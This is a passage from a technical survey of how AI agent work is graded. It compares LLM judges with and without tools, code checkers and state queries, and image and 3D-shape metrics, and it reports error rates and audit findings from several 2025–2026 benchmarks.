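Expert labels from other studies can also be disputed. Rosset and colleagues applied their own guidelines to 30 runs that the experts in *AgentRewardBench* had passed, and rejected eight. In one of those eight, the user wanted the listing whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but the agent chose one with a phone screenshot.

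### Giving the judge tools

A judge with tools can open the workbook itself. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the benefit by having the same models judge 516 agent runs with and without tools. The runs covered 155 tasks involving web search, files and databases, and office software. For all but the search tasks, the researchers replayed the agent's actions to rebuild the final state so the judge could inspect it live.

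Tools raised GPT-5 mini's average F1 from 59 to 72 and DeepSeek V3.2's from 64 to 77. GPT-5 mini gained 31 points on presentations, 24 on text documents and 18 on spreadsheets, but only 2 on databases. Raising the step limit also helped, especially when the limit was low. More reasoning effort didn't help consistently.

However, tools did not always make up for a weaker model. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75 without tools, which is higher than GPT-5 mini's score with them. The labels also vary in quality. People checked the labels for file, database and office tasks, but the labels for some search tasks came from a majority vote of six LLMs, so F1 on those tasks measures agreement with other models.

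### BankerVerifierBench

*Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compares judges that see different kinds of evidence about the same work. Its test set, BankerVerifierBench, appeared in November 2026 and uses 24 of the 100 tasks in BankerToolBench. Those tasks take a junior investment banker five hours on average and require valuation models, slide decks and similar files. Each task has one agent run, half of them by Gemini 2.5 Pro and half by GLM-5.

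The rubrics contain 67 to 128 criteria per task, 2,464 in all. Two practising investment bankers independently graded every criterion in the original files. They agreed on 92.1% of the criteria (kappa 0.82). A senior reviewer then settled the disagreements and corrected other mistakes. In the final labels, 66.3% of the criteria are met.

The study compares four judges:

- AutoRubric reads the full trajectory and grades each criterion in a separate call. It never opens the files.
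- Archipelago finds the files that changed during the run, extracts their content and grades each criterion in a separate call.
- Agent-as-a-Judge, a system from 2024 that gave the wider approach its name, follows a fixed workflow to locate and read files.
- Gandalf, which Dücker and colleagues built, is an adaptive judge. It works on a copy of the agent's files, in the agent's own environment, and can run code there. On the banking tasks it also has the trajectory. One session covers about half of a task's rubric.

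The table shows the results when all four ran on Gemini 3 Flash. F1 refers to the unmet criteria, and the cost is for grading all 24 tasks once. OpenClaw is a second, unreleased set of tasks in which agents act as personal assistants that manage calendars, messages and bookings.

| Judge | Banking: error rate | Banking: F1 | Banking: cost | OpenClaw: error rate | OpenClaw: F1 | OpenClaw: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
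| Gandalf | 9.2% | 0.864 | $9.81 | 5.3% | 0.955 | $7.68 |
| Archipelago | 10.3% | 0.852 | $46.73 | 21.8% | 0.842 | $1.53 |
| AutoRubric | 11.1% | 0.80–0.86 | $80.92 | 7.6% | 0.934 | $1.43 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | 18.5% | 0.702 | $53.25 | 19.8% | 0.827 | $12.12 |

(The range for AutoRubric follows from its error rate. The exact value depends on how its errors divide into false passes and false fails.)

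On the banking tasks, the difference in F1 between Gandalf and Archipelago is within the margin of error. Gandalf's clearer advantage is its lower cost, largely because it grades about 50 criteria in one session and so opens each file once. With four criteria per session, its cost rises to $72. AutoRubric must resend the whole trajectory for every criterion. With GPT-5.4, a single task cost $189, and the researchers stopped the test.

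Grading many criteria per session had little effect on Gandalf's F1, which was 0.858 with 64 criteria, 0.880 with 16 and 0.870 with four. In RuVerBench, by contrast, grading four or five criteria per call considerably reduced accuracy on coding trajectories. A likely reason is that Gandalf can return to the files for each criterion, while a single-call judge must find all the evidence in one reading.

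Gandalf's 9.2% error rate isn't comparable to the 7.9% of criteria on which the two bankers disagreed, because only one banker differed from the final label in each disagreement. The average banker was therefore wrong on about 4% of criteria, plus any mistakes that both made and the reviewer corrected. Gandalf's error rate may be about twice as high, though the comparison favors the bankers because the final labels started from their own grades.

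### Which criteria stay hard

Dücker and colleagues sorted the criteria by the kind of check they require. The table gives error rates for six of their nine types.

| Type of criterion | Criteria | Gandalf | Archipelago | AutoRubric | Agent-as-a-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed value matches the brief or source | 399 | 4.8% | 5.3% | 5.9% | 11.8% |
| A required section, file or column exists | 322 | 4.9% | 7.0% | 7.0% | 13.6% |
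| A calculated figure is correct | 522 | 7.0% | 9.0% | 11.8% | 19.3% |
| The work follows accounting conventions | 113 | 10.9% | 13.0% | 16.2% | 23.9% |
| A value agrees across sheets or files | 227 | 15.4% | 14.5% | 14.1% | 28.8% |
| Fonts, colours and layout are right | 406 | 16.1% | 16.2% | 17.0% | 25.0% |

AutoRubric does well on fixed values because the trajectory usually contains the code that wrote them. Opening the files helps most with calculations and accounting conventions. It doesn't help with values that must agree across files, where AutoRubric had the lowest error rate without opening any. These cross-file values and the visual criteria make up 26% of the rubrics but account for about 44% of Gandalf's errors. Some of those errors may come from disputable labels, since two bankers could easily differ over whether a slide looks professional. Measuring how often experts agree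 with each other on each type of criterion would help separate hard checks from ambiguous ones.

The Gandalf judge can receive a guidance file, written once for all tasks, that explains banking conventions and suggests what to inspect. In a separate experiment, this guidance made Gandalf stricter. It marked 2.2 percentage points more criteria as unmet, finding more of the real defects but also raising more false alarms. These effects roughly cancelled out, with no clear change in F1. Access to market data and company filings made no clear difference either, probably because the agent had already saved the relevant data among its files and many criteria stated the expected number. Both aids might matter more with vaguer rubrics.

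### Equal F1, different scores

With Gemini 3 Flash, Gandalf's false pass rate was 14% and its false fail rate was 7%. Because more criteria were met than unmet, it made almost as many false fails (111) as false passes (115), and it marked 66.4% of the criteria as met, compared with 66.3% for the bankers. With GPT-6.1 Sol, Gandalf's F1 was 0.849, which is not clearly different from its F1 with Gemini 3 Flash. But its false pass rate was about 3% and its false fail rate was 16%, so it would have marked only 56% of the criteria as met, lowering the same agents' scores by ten points.

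Strictness reduces accuracy more when the judge has incomplete evidence. Archipelago's F1 fell from 0.852 with Gemini 3 Flash to 0.765 with GPT-5.4, which wrongly failed about 24% of the met criteria. Gandalf's F1 with GPT-5.4 was 0.892. Perhaps GPT-5.4 fails a criterion when it can't find the evidence, which is reasonable if it can search the files but unfair if the extraction left out evidence.

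### How the ranking changed on OpenClaw

Archipelago was second on the banking tasks but had the highest error rate on OpenClaw, where it wrongly failed half of the criteria the agent had met. Comparing files may not reveal whether the agent sent a message or created a calendar entry. AutoRubric moved up to second place, probably because the trajectory records the agent's tool calls. It cost less than a fifth as much as Gandalf, so a benchmark builder whose tasks consist mostly of such actions may reasonably prefer it.

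F1 values on the two sets aren't directly comparable, because 60% of the OpenClaw criteria are unmet. A judge that marked every OpenClaw criterion as unmet would score 0.747, the same as Agent-as-a-Judge with GPT-5.4 Mini.

Gandalf's developers, who also helped build BankerToolBench, produced these results, and each set has only 24 tasks. A comparison with RewardKit makes it less likely that Gandalf does well only because it suits a test its developers helped build. Another team developed RewardKit at the same time, and it also lets a model inspect the files in the agent's environment. On the banking tasks, RewardKit's F1 was within 0.012 of Gandalf's with each of four models, and it cost 24–44% less. On OpenClaw, with GPT-5.4 Mini, RewardKit cost less than half as much as Gandalf and scored 0.941 to Gandalf's 0.923, a difference within the margin of error.

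## Code tests and checks of the final state

Much of what an LLM judge with tools does, such as opening a workbook and recomputing a total, doesn't require a model. A deterministic checker can do it faster and more cheaply if its author understood the task and anticipated the valid solutions.

### Four families of checkers

*Unit tests* run the agent's code and check the results. They allow any coding style, but they still have to call the code somehow. If a test calls a function named `monthly_total` and the task never mentioned that name, correct code that uses a different name will fail.

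*Answer matching* compares the agent's final answer with a stored one. The strictest version requires identical text. Looser versions look for required or forbidden phrases, compare lists in any order, or accept a number x that is close enough to the stored value v:

|x − v| ≤ ε (absolute tolerance)

|x − v| ≤ ε × |v| (relative tolerance)

If the correct sales total is $1,284,310.55, an absolute tolerance of one cent rejects an answer that is off by a dollar, while a relative tolerance of 1% accepts one that is off by $12,000.

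*File parsing* reads the structure of a saved file, such as the formulas in a workbook or the headings in a document. It doesn't need the application that made the file, but what the file stores can differ from what users see when they open it.

*State queries* read the data held by an application or its database. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of desktop tasks, uses whichever route is most reliable for each application. These routes include SQL queries for programs that keep their records in a database, LibreOffice's programming interface for office files, and debugging interfaces for browsers. For example, in a task that uses the reference manager Zotero, the checker confirms that the collection "Vision" is directly under "Papers".

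Programs can also compare images, though that raises different problems.

### A check for the sales total

Suppose the instructions for the sales task ask for a labelled total that a formula computes. The following checker accepts the total on any sheet and in any cell:

```
expected = sum of the amounts in the original data file
open the agent's workbook
for each cell whose text is "Total":
    result = the cell to its right
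    if result contains a formula
       and |stored value of result − expected| ≤ 0.01:
        return PASS
return FAIL
```

The checker wrongly fails some correct workbooks. Suppose the agent builds the workbook with a script and writes `=SUM(Sales!D2:D1201)` next to the label. A spreadsheet file stores each formula and its last calculated value, but some scripting libraries write only the formula, leaving the value empty until a spreadsheet program recalculates the file. The checker reads the empty value and fails the workbook, even though a manager who opens it sees the right total.

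A check that the total cell contains a formula with the right value also passes some faulty workbooks. If the agent types `=1284310.55`, the cell passes, but the total won't change when someone corrects a sales figure.

Both errors are easy to fix. The checker can recalculate the workbook before reading it. It can also add $100 to one sale in a copy and confirm that the total rises by $100. But the checker would still pass a workbook with the right total on one sheet and a wrong "Total" on another, because it stops at the first match.

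### OpenComputer's checkers against an LLM judge

OpenComputer has 1,000 tasks in 33 applications, with an average of 6.9 checks per task. The score is the share of checks that pass, and a task counts as a success only if every check passes. A model wrote the checkers for each application and tested them on the running software.

Wei and colleagues then looked for remaining errors by having an agent attempt 450 simple tasks and an LLM judge grade the same runs. The judge and the checkers disagreed on 159 runs, and the checker was at fault in 76 of them. An automatic procedure repaired 68 of the 76.

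One of the errors was in the checker for a task in darktable, a photo editor. The agent had correctly tagged three images, but the checker looked for the tags in the wrong database. The query failed because the table wasn't there, and the checker treated the failed query as evidence that the tags didn't exist, so it marked four of the ten criteria as unmet. A checker that reported its own errors separately from the agent's would have exposed the bug immediately.

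To compare the finished checkers with an LLM judge, Wei and colleagues had human annotators grade completed runs of 120 tasks. Both graders used the same checklist.

| Grader | Agreement with humans on whole tasks | Agreement on checklist items |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded checkers | 113 of 120 (94%) | 97.3% |
| LLM judge | 95 of 120 (79%) | 92.2% |

The checkers' lead over the judge grows from five points on items to 15 points on whole tasks, a gap that is unlikely to be chance. But before the repairs, the checkers agreed with humans on only about 85% of tasks, six points more than the judge. Much of their lead on tasks therefore came from the repairs, which used an LLM judge to find the checkers' mistakes.

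The evidence available to each grader explains much of the rest. The judge read the agent's reasoning and actions, picked the steps that seemed relevant to each criterion and looked at those screenshots, and it could retrieve more. In one task, the agent had to enter "alpha" and "beta" in adjacent spreadsheet cells but typed both words into one. The correct and incorrect results look almost the same in a screenshot, but a checker that reads the cells can tell them apart. A terminal window shows only the latest lines of output, so an earlier error message may never appear in a screenshot. A missing output file is also easier to detect by looking in the folder.

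A judge with tools, like those in AJ-Bench, could have read the same cells and folders, so OpenComputer doesn't show how checkers compare with a judge that can inspect files.

The choice of tasks may also favour the checkers. Wei and colleagues excluded 17 generated tasks because code could not reliably check at least one criterion, such as whether an arrow in a diagram really connects two boxes. This exclusion alone can't explain the result, since 17 tasks in about 1,000 would add only two to a sample of 120. Task generation may have a larger effect, because the system selects goals whose results a program can inspect and writes criteria to match. The human graders used the same criteria, so the comparison can't reveal requirements that the criteria left out.

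### False fails

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 failed runs from five benchmarks, using two LLM judges and two groups of human reviewers. They found that 10.7% of the failures were checker errors and another 4.7% came from broken tasks, such as a web search that ran into a CAPTCHA.

| Benchmark | What its checker reads | Failed runs reviewed | Checker errors | Broken tasks |
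|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Final state of files and applications | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | Answer text, web address and page content | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | The same, plus visual evidence | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | Records in a business application | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | Answer text | 23 | 0 | 5 |

State queries look best here because WorkArena's checker made no detected errors. But it was tested on only 24 runs, and a checker with a true error rate of 10% would make no errors in that many runs about 8% of the time. The labels are also uncertain. On the 104 runs that both human groups reviewed, which included all the cases where the LLM judges disagreed, one group considered 20% of the fails wrong and the other 13.5%.

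The 10.7% is a share of the runs the checker failed, while the false fail rate is a share of successful runs. Suppose the checker passes 40 of an agent's 100 runs, all correctly, and 10.7% of the 60 fails are checker errors. The checker then fails about 6.4 of 46.4 successful runs, a false fail rate of 14%.

Developers can easily mistake checker errors for poor performance by the model. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), whose benchmark asks coding agents to rebuild old software, lists 28 defects in its checkers, 24 of which caused false fails. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the model. Running the reference solution through the checker hadn't exposed every problem, partly because the reference and the grading formula can share assumptions. The researchers therefore also solved each case by following the instructions given to agents,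 to see whether the required accuracy was attainable.

### False passes

Few people investigate a pass, so finding false passes usually takes deliberately wrong work. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, describe a way to produce it. They start from a reference solution and create several variants:

- The reference itself must pass.
- An attempt that does nothing must fail.
- A *near-miss*, such as the reference with one step missing or one value changed, must fail.
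- An *equivalent*, such as the reference with a harmless extra step, must pass.

For some benchmarks, they also delete one check at a time from the checker. If every variant still gets the same verdict, the set of variants is too weak to test that check. They found many defects:

| Benchmark | Tasks tested | Tasks with a confirmed defect |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench | 146 | 57: in 33 the checker accepts a near-miss, and in 24 the database check accepts doing nothing |
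| DeepSWE (coding) | 106 | 36: full marks for a reference patch with one block of changes removed |
| Agents' Last Exam | 82 | 27: the checker accepts wrong work or rejects correct work |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 33 | 6: the checker accepts a damaged output |

In 23 of the τ²-bench airline tasks, an agent that does nothing earns full marks. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist's do-nothing test would catch this problem, but not checkers that accept near-misses. In the 33 tasks where the checker accepted some near-misses, it caught only 53% of near-misses on average.

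Some checkers in Agents' Last Exam measure the wrong thing. One task requires the agent to assign transactions to customers, but its checker compares only five overall counts, so it gives full marks when every transaction is assigned to "unknown customer". Another checker tests a statistical analysis by searching the script for certain text, so it passes a script that contains that text in a line that never runs, even when the results are random numbers.

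These figures count tasks with a defect, so they don't measure the false pass rate, which depends on how often agents make the mistakes that a checker misses. Zhang and colleagues conclude that official checkers are more often too lenient than too strict, the opposite of the pattern in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*. Differences in method probably explain some of this disagreement, because reviewing failed runs mainly reveals false fails, while testing near-misses mainly reveals false passes.

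Checkers that models write may instead be too strict. Zhang and colleagues had models write checkers for Terminal-Bench without seeing a solution, and the checkers from their own system accepted only 45% of the reference solutions.

Some checkers do much better. In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026), the checker wrongly accepted 3 of 800 outputs known to be invalid and rejected 6 of 400 known to be valid. All six false fails were surfaces with the right shape but a different mesh (the network of small polygons that represents a surface). On 200 cases with blinded human grades, the false pass and false fail rates were both 2%.

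### The SWE-bench Pro audit

The best models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, which grades patches with hidden tests as SWE-bench does, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited the benchmark in 2026. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as potentially broken. OpenAI reviewed those in two ways:

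1. AI agents investigated each task with access to its code and could run the tests. After several independent investigations, a researcher read the summaries and made the final decision. This review classed 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
2. Five experienced software engineers reviewed each task. They formed an opinion from the problem statement, tests and reference solution before using the automated analysis as supporting context. They classed 249 tasks as broken, or 34.1%.

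The estimate of about 30% lies between the two results. OpenAI sorted the problems into four types:

| Problem | Effect on the grade |
|---|---|
| Overly strict tests require details that the instructions don't mention | Correct patches fail |
| Underspecified instructions omit requirements that the tests enforce | Reasonable patches fail |
| Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested feature | Incomplete patches pass |
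| Misleading instructions point to the wrong behaviour | Patches that follow the instructions fail |

The engineers and the agents agreed on the type of problem in 74% of cases. They differed most on low-coverage tests, which the engineers chose as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents for 4.1%. Agents may therefore be worse at noticing what a test leaves out than at noticing an unreasonable demand.

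The true share of broken tasks could be higher than 30%, because nobody gave the 445 unflagged tasks the same detailed review. The engineers also saw the automated analysis before assigning their final labels, so the two reviews aren't fully independent.

A model can still pass a broken task. If 30% of the tasks are broken and a model passes 80.3% of all tasks, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Low-coverage tests explain some of these passes. Memorization may explain others, since OpenAI found in its earlier review of SWE-bench Verified that models were more likely to pass underspecified tests if they had seen the problems in training. Removing the broken tasks could therefore raise or lower a model's score.

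### What maintainers think of patches that pass

A patch that fixes the reported bug may still be unfit for a project. The evaluation group METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches by AI models from 2024 and 2025. Without being told where each patch came from, the maintainers decided whether to merge it (add it to the project's main code) or request changes. METR counted patches that had failed the tests as rejected. In a small check covering 27 issues, only one had a valid patch that the tests had wrongly rejected.

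The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a rate of 34% gets an adjusted rate of 50%. The adjusted rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the test score, compared with 34.9 points without the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

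The size of the adjusted gap depends heavily on the 68%, which comes from just 47 patches and has a 95% interval of about 54% to 80%. METR's two gaps imply average rates of about 58% for the tests and 23% for the maintainers before adjustment, so across that interval the adjusted gap could be about 16 to 29 points. METR's confidence intervals leave out this uncertainty. The adjustment also assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones.

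Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the bug or broke other code, so they are false passes even by the benchmark's own standard. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Tests that check only behaviour can't detect these faults, so a patch that passes may fix the bug and still not be ready to merge.

In the study, maintainers ignored missing tests, which helped the models. But the models had no chance to revise their patches after a review, which human contributors normally do. METR therefore doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do. Newer models may also write cleaner code.

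Benchmark builders can include the missing standards in the grade. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, builds on criteria that open-source maintainers wrote to measure whether a patch is fit to merge. Patches that fail a blocking criterion score zero.

### Repairing checkers with expert scores

*OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has 100 office tasks that take people 2.3 hours on average, and it grades them entirely with code. A language model drafted each rubric and experts revised it. A coding agent then turned the rubric into a checking program and reviewed the program for mismatches with the rubric. Finally, experts inspected the program's logic item by item.

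Next, experts graded deliverables from AI agents, and Zhou and colleagues compared the expert and code scores on every rubric item. They traced each disagreement to one of four causes:

| Cause | Repair | Possible case in the sales task |
|---|---|---|
| An error in the code | Correct the checker | The checker reads a formula's value before recalculating it |
| An ambiguous criterion | Rewrite the criterion | "States the total" leaves open whether a figure in a table counts |
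| Experts apply different standards | Agree on a standard | One expert accepts a total rounded to the nearest thousand |
| More than one valid solution | Extend the checker | The agent puts the total on a separate summary sheet |

Comparing individual items matters because errors can cancel out in a total score. A checker that wrongly passes one item and wrongly fails another of equal weight would still match the expert's total.

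Zhou and colleagues repeated the process until the scores were "sufficiently aligned", but don't report a final agreement rate. As with a tuned LLM judge, a meaningful rate would require a separate set of expert-graded deliverables.

Experts should start by regrading the human submissions that scored zero, to find out how many are false fails. At least two people did each task, and a senior expert checked every submission and requested revisions until it met the requirements. Yet even the best submission for each task scored only 27.8 out of 100 on average, and 29% of these best submissions scored zero. A deliverable scores zero if it fails any usability check or if penalties for damage cancel all its credit. Some zeros may be right, because the senior expert's check didn't cover every detail.

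### Making answer matching less brittle

TimeWarp tests web agents on old and new versions of the same websites. Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *TIMEWARP*, grade 229 of its 231 goals with answer matching, and use several rules to prevent the usual errors:

- Before comparing answers, the checker removes differences in capital letters, accents, spacing and text formatting.
- It matches whole words, so "10" doesn't match part of "100".
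- It reads "13th", "thirteen" and "57.7 million" as numbers, and requires exact equality unless the task allows a tolerance.
- It can accept several alternative answers.
- It reports its own failures as errors instead of giving the agent a zero.

For each goal, a model wrote the matching rule, three correct answers and three near-misses. A second model searched for answers that the rule would wrongly accept or reject. The finished rule had to accept all the correct answers and reject both the near-misses and the answers to other tasks. The process also uncovered five errors in the reference answers.

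The checkers agreed with a GPT-5.1 judge on 99.87% of runs by a strong agent that followed human-edited plans. But that agent succeeded in about 98.6% of its runs, so a checker that passed every run would have agreed with the judge about 98.6% of the time. The figures fit 768 runs with 11 failures and one disagreement. If so, the checkers caught at least ten of the 11 failures. That is encouraging, but 11 failures provide very little evidence about false passes, and agents that fail more often will produce a wider range of wrong answers.

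The 99.87% also measures agreement with a model rather than with people. Ishmam and Marino checked the judge separately and found it agreed with humans on 98.5% of 200 runs. A more direct test would have people grade a few hundred of weaker agents' answers, about half of them wrong, and compare those grades with the checkers' verdicts.

### What checkable tasks leave out

Another way to get accurate checkers is to admit only tasks that code can grade. Zhou and colleagues removed some subjective requirements from office workers' requests and reworded others as properties that a program can check. Agents' Last Exam also relies on a deterministic checker for each task.

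Under such a rule, the benchmark could still check the sales task's total and whether the chart exists, but it would have to drop the questions of whether the chart misleads and whether the memo explains the figures. It could replace those questions with checks such as requiring the memo to contain the word "refunds", but an agent could then get full marks for a memo that no manager would find useful.

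The rule also affects how people write instructions. One OpenComputer task asks the agent to arrange a short piano piece for a quartet, but the instructions specify every note of the viola and cello parts. Someone who wanted an arrangement would normally leave those choices to the arranger, and then no fixed list of notes could serve as the answer. As written, the task tests whether an agent can operate music software and follow detailed instructions, but it provides almost no evidence of whether the agent can arrange music.

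METR's study suggests that these omissions could affect comparisons between agents, because the agents that do best on the checkable parts may not do best on the rest. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 passed the tests about equally often, but GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality. METR also estimated how long a task, measured in human working time, each model could complete with a 50% chance of success. The estimate was 39 minutes for GPT-5 and 35 minutes for Claude Opus 4 when success was judged by the tests, but 2 minutes for GPT-5 and 4 minutes for Claude Opus 4 when it was judged by the maintainers' decisions. METR warns that these estimates are unstable, so the reversal may not be real, but a benchmark that used only the tests could not have detected it.

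Benchmark builders who exclude tasks can show what was lost by publishing how many they removed and why. Wei and colleagues report excluding 17 tasks and plan to release those tasks, along with an LLM judge for the criteria that code can't check.

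## Image metrics and visual judging

A checker can confirm that a chart plots the right cells, but a label may still cover half the bars in the picture a manager sees. An image metric measures how much that picture differs from a reference picture. A vision model can instead rate the picture or answer questions about it.

### Rendering the two images

An image metric compares the picture that the agent's file or code produces (the *rendered output*) with a picture of the correct result (the *reference*). The same software should render both, at the same size and with the same fonts. For a web page, the browser window (the *viewport*) must also be the same size. If one window is 50 pixels narrower, a line of text may wrap and push everything below it down, and the metric then counts much of the page as wrong.

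In *Vision2Code*, Periasami, Wang and Dhingra (2026) had models write Python code that redraws a given image. Their renderer takes the figure's size from the source image, fixes the resolution at 100 dots per inch and turns off automatic cropping. Code that crashes or produces no valid image scores zero before any comparison.

### Four image metrics

*Mean squared error* (MSE) compares the images pixel by pixel. For N pixels with brightness x and y, from 0 for black to 1 for white,

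MSE = (1/N) × Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)²

Many papers report PSNR, which is the same measure on a logarithmic scale with higher values for closer images.

Suppose a reference chart is a white image 100 pixels wide, with a black vertical bar 10 pixels wide running from top to bottom. If the agent's version leaves out the bar, 10% of the pixels change and the MSE is 0.10. If the agent draws the bar 10 pixels too far to the right, 10% of the pixels turn white and another 10% turn black, so the MSE is 0.20. The image with no bar gets the better score, though anyone reading the chart would prefer the one with the misplaced bar.

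*Structural similarity* (SSIM) compares small windows of the two images and averages the results:

SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂))

Here μ is the average brightness in a window, σ² is its variance, σₓᵧ is the covariance between the two windows, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that keep the division stable. Identical images score 1. SSIM detects blur and lost edges well, but it still compares each spot only with the same spot in the other image. With windows seven pixels wide, SSIM is about 0.83 for the missing bar and 0.68 for the moved one, so it ranks the moved bar as the worse match, as MSE does. Nearly all of the 0.83 comes from windows that are blank in both images.

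*Learned perceptual distance* (LPIPS) passes both images through a neural network for image recognition and compares the network's internal features f at several layers l:

LPIPS = Σₗ (1 / HₗWₗ) × Σ ‖wₗ ⊙ (fₗ(x) − fₗ(y))‖²

The inner sum runs over all Hₗ × Wₗ positions in a layer. Researchers fitted the weights wₗ to people's judgments of which of two distorted images looked closer to an original. Lower values mean more similar images. Each feature covers an area of the image, so small shifts matter less than they do for MSE.

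*CLIP similarity* uses a model that learned to match images with captions. The model turns each image into a single vector, and the metric is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Captions rarely mention how tall a bar is, so the vectors mostly describe the subject and general style of an image.

| Metric | Defects it registers | Defects it can miss or exaggerate |
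|---|---|---|
| MSE, PSNR | Changes to large filled areas | Misses a wrong digit; exaggerates harmless shifts |
| SSIM | Blur, lost edges and contrast | Misses small faults on a blank background; exaggerates shifts |
| LPIPS | Changed shapes and textures | Misses wrong values that look much like the right ones |
| CLIP similarity | The wrong kind of page or chart | Misses local layout faults, labels and exact values |

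### Agreement with human ratings

Periasami and colleagues compared several of these metrics with human ratings. Four annotators independently rated 180 pairs of source and redrawn images from 0 to 5. The images included charts, geometry, circuits, documents and 3D scenes.

| Method | Correlation with the average human rating |
|---|---|
| SSIM | −0.05 |
| PSNR | 0.06 |
| CLIP similarity | 0.44 |
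| Similarity of Qwen3-VL image embeddings | 0.63 |
| DreamSim (a learned perceptual metric) | 0.69 |
| Vision-model judges with one general rubric | 0.79 and 0.81 |
| Vision-model judges with a rubric for each dataset | 0.84 and 0.85 |

SSIM and PSNR were practically useless here. Both depend heavily on how much blank background an image has, so pooling such different images may make the metrics look worse than they are. They might do better at ranking several attempts at the same chart.

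The vision-model judges agreed with the four annotators' average about as well as another person would. Based on how closely the annotators agreed with each other, a fifth annotator would have had a correlation of about 0.83 with that average. Switching from the best similarity metric to a judge with a general rubric helped more than tailoring the rubric to each dataset.

*ChatVis* (2025) describes structural similarity (SSIM) as often closer to human intuition than pixel-wise measures. That is reasonable when the content stays in place, as when compression blurs a photograph, but code that redraws a chart usually moves things by a few pixels, which SSIM handles badly. The study did not test LPIPS, but *From Pixel to Coding* (2026) found that LPIPS aligned better than PSNR, SSIM or colour difference with MMOS, an opinion score for scientific figures. MMOS is itself a stand-in for human ratings,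 so the evidence for LPIPS is indirect.

Designers and developers notice faults in web pages that barely affect CLIP similarity. In *DOne* (2026), 20 of them chose the best of several systems' copies of 50 real web pages. They heavily penalised local visual faults, and one system, DCGen, got only 2.6% of the votes despite a reasonable CLIP score. Counting only first choices exaggerates the gap, since a system that always came a close second would get no votes.

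*FullFront* (2025) compared how metrics and human experts rank models that build web pages. A visual score from Google's Gemini had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the experts when the models copied an image and 0.83 when they worked from a text description. CLIP similarity tracked the experts well on image-based tasks, but its correlation fell to 0.31 on text descriptions, where a good page need not look like the reference. These figures are for rankings of models, in which errors on single pages partly average out, so they don't show how well any metric grades one page.

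### Matching elements

Comparing the elements of a page separately avoids some of the problems with pixels. Si, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Design2Code*, took this approach early on. Their program finds the blocks of text in screenshots of the reference and the generated page, pairs them by their text, and calculates four scores:

- Block match is the area of the paired blocks divided by the area of all blocks in both pages, so missing and invented blocks both lower it.
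- Text similarity is twice the number of shared characters divided by the total number of characters in the two blocks.
- Position similarity is 1 − max(|Δx|, |Δy|), where Δx and Δy are the distances between the blocks' centres as shares of the page's width and height.
- Colour similarity uses CIEDE2000, a formula for how different two colours look to people.

Si and colleagues add CLIP similarity, calculated after masking the text. If the bar in the example had a label that moved with it, the label's position similarity would be 0.90, while a missing label would lower the block match. Element scores can therefore distinguish the two faults that pixel error ranks in the wrong order. But they are weak at checking exact values. A sales total of "$1,284,510" in place of "$1,284,310" still has a text similarity of 90%.

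To test the scores, Si and colleagues had five crowd workers judge each pair of generated pages, using 100 reference pages. A statistical model based on the five measures predicted 79.9% of the majority choices in a separate test set. Position and block match had the largest weights, while text similarity had a negative weight. Si and colleagues think people look at layout before they read the text. The negative weight could also come from overlap between text similarity and block match. Professional designers might have chosen differently from the crowd workers.

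A program can often check a chart by reading its data instead of its image. *ChartAnchor* (2025) extracts the plotted values from the chart objects that the code creates, and *RealChart2Code* (2026) compares the data handling in the code while judges score the appearance. The image still needs a separate check because, as *From Charts to Code* (2025) points out, overlapping elements, poor scaling and clashing colours appear only when the code runs.

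### Distances between 3D shapes

Metrics for computer-aided design (CAD) models compare volumes or surfaces. *Intersection over union* (IoU) divides the volume that two shapes share by the volume that they cover together. *Chamfer distance* uses points sampled from the two surfaces, X and Y. It averages the distance from each point to the nearest point on the other surface, in both directions:

CD = (1/|X|) Σₓ minᵧ ‖x − y‖ + (1/|Y|) Σᵧ minₓ ‖x − y‖

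*Hausdorff distance* takes the largest of these nearest distances instead of the average.

Suppose a steel plate measures 100 × 100 × 10 mm and should have a 6 mm bolt hole through the middle. If the agent forgets the hole, the IoU is 0.997 and the Chamfer distance is about 0.02 mm, although nobody can bolt the plate down. The Hausdorff distance is about 5 mm, because points halfway down the hole's wall are that far from the nearest surface of the solid plate. A perfect plate shifted 10 mm sideways has an IoU of only 0.82, so a benchmark should align the shapes first unless position is part of the task.

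Sampling also matters. *CADDesigner* (2025) samples 2,048 points from each surface, and only about 16 of them would fall on the wall of this hole. *DrawScore* (2026) instead compares engineering drawings projected from the models, because engineers usually look for errors that way.

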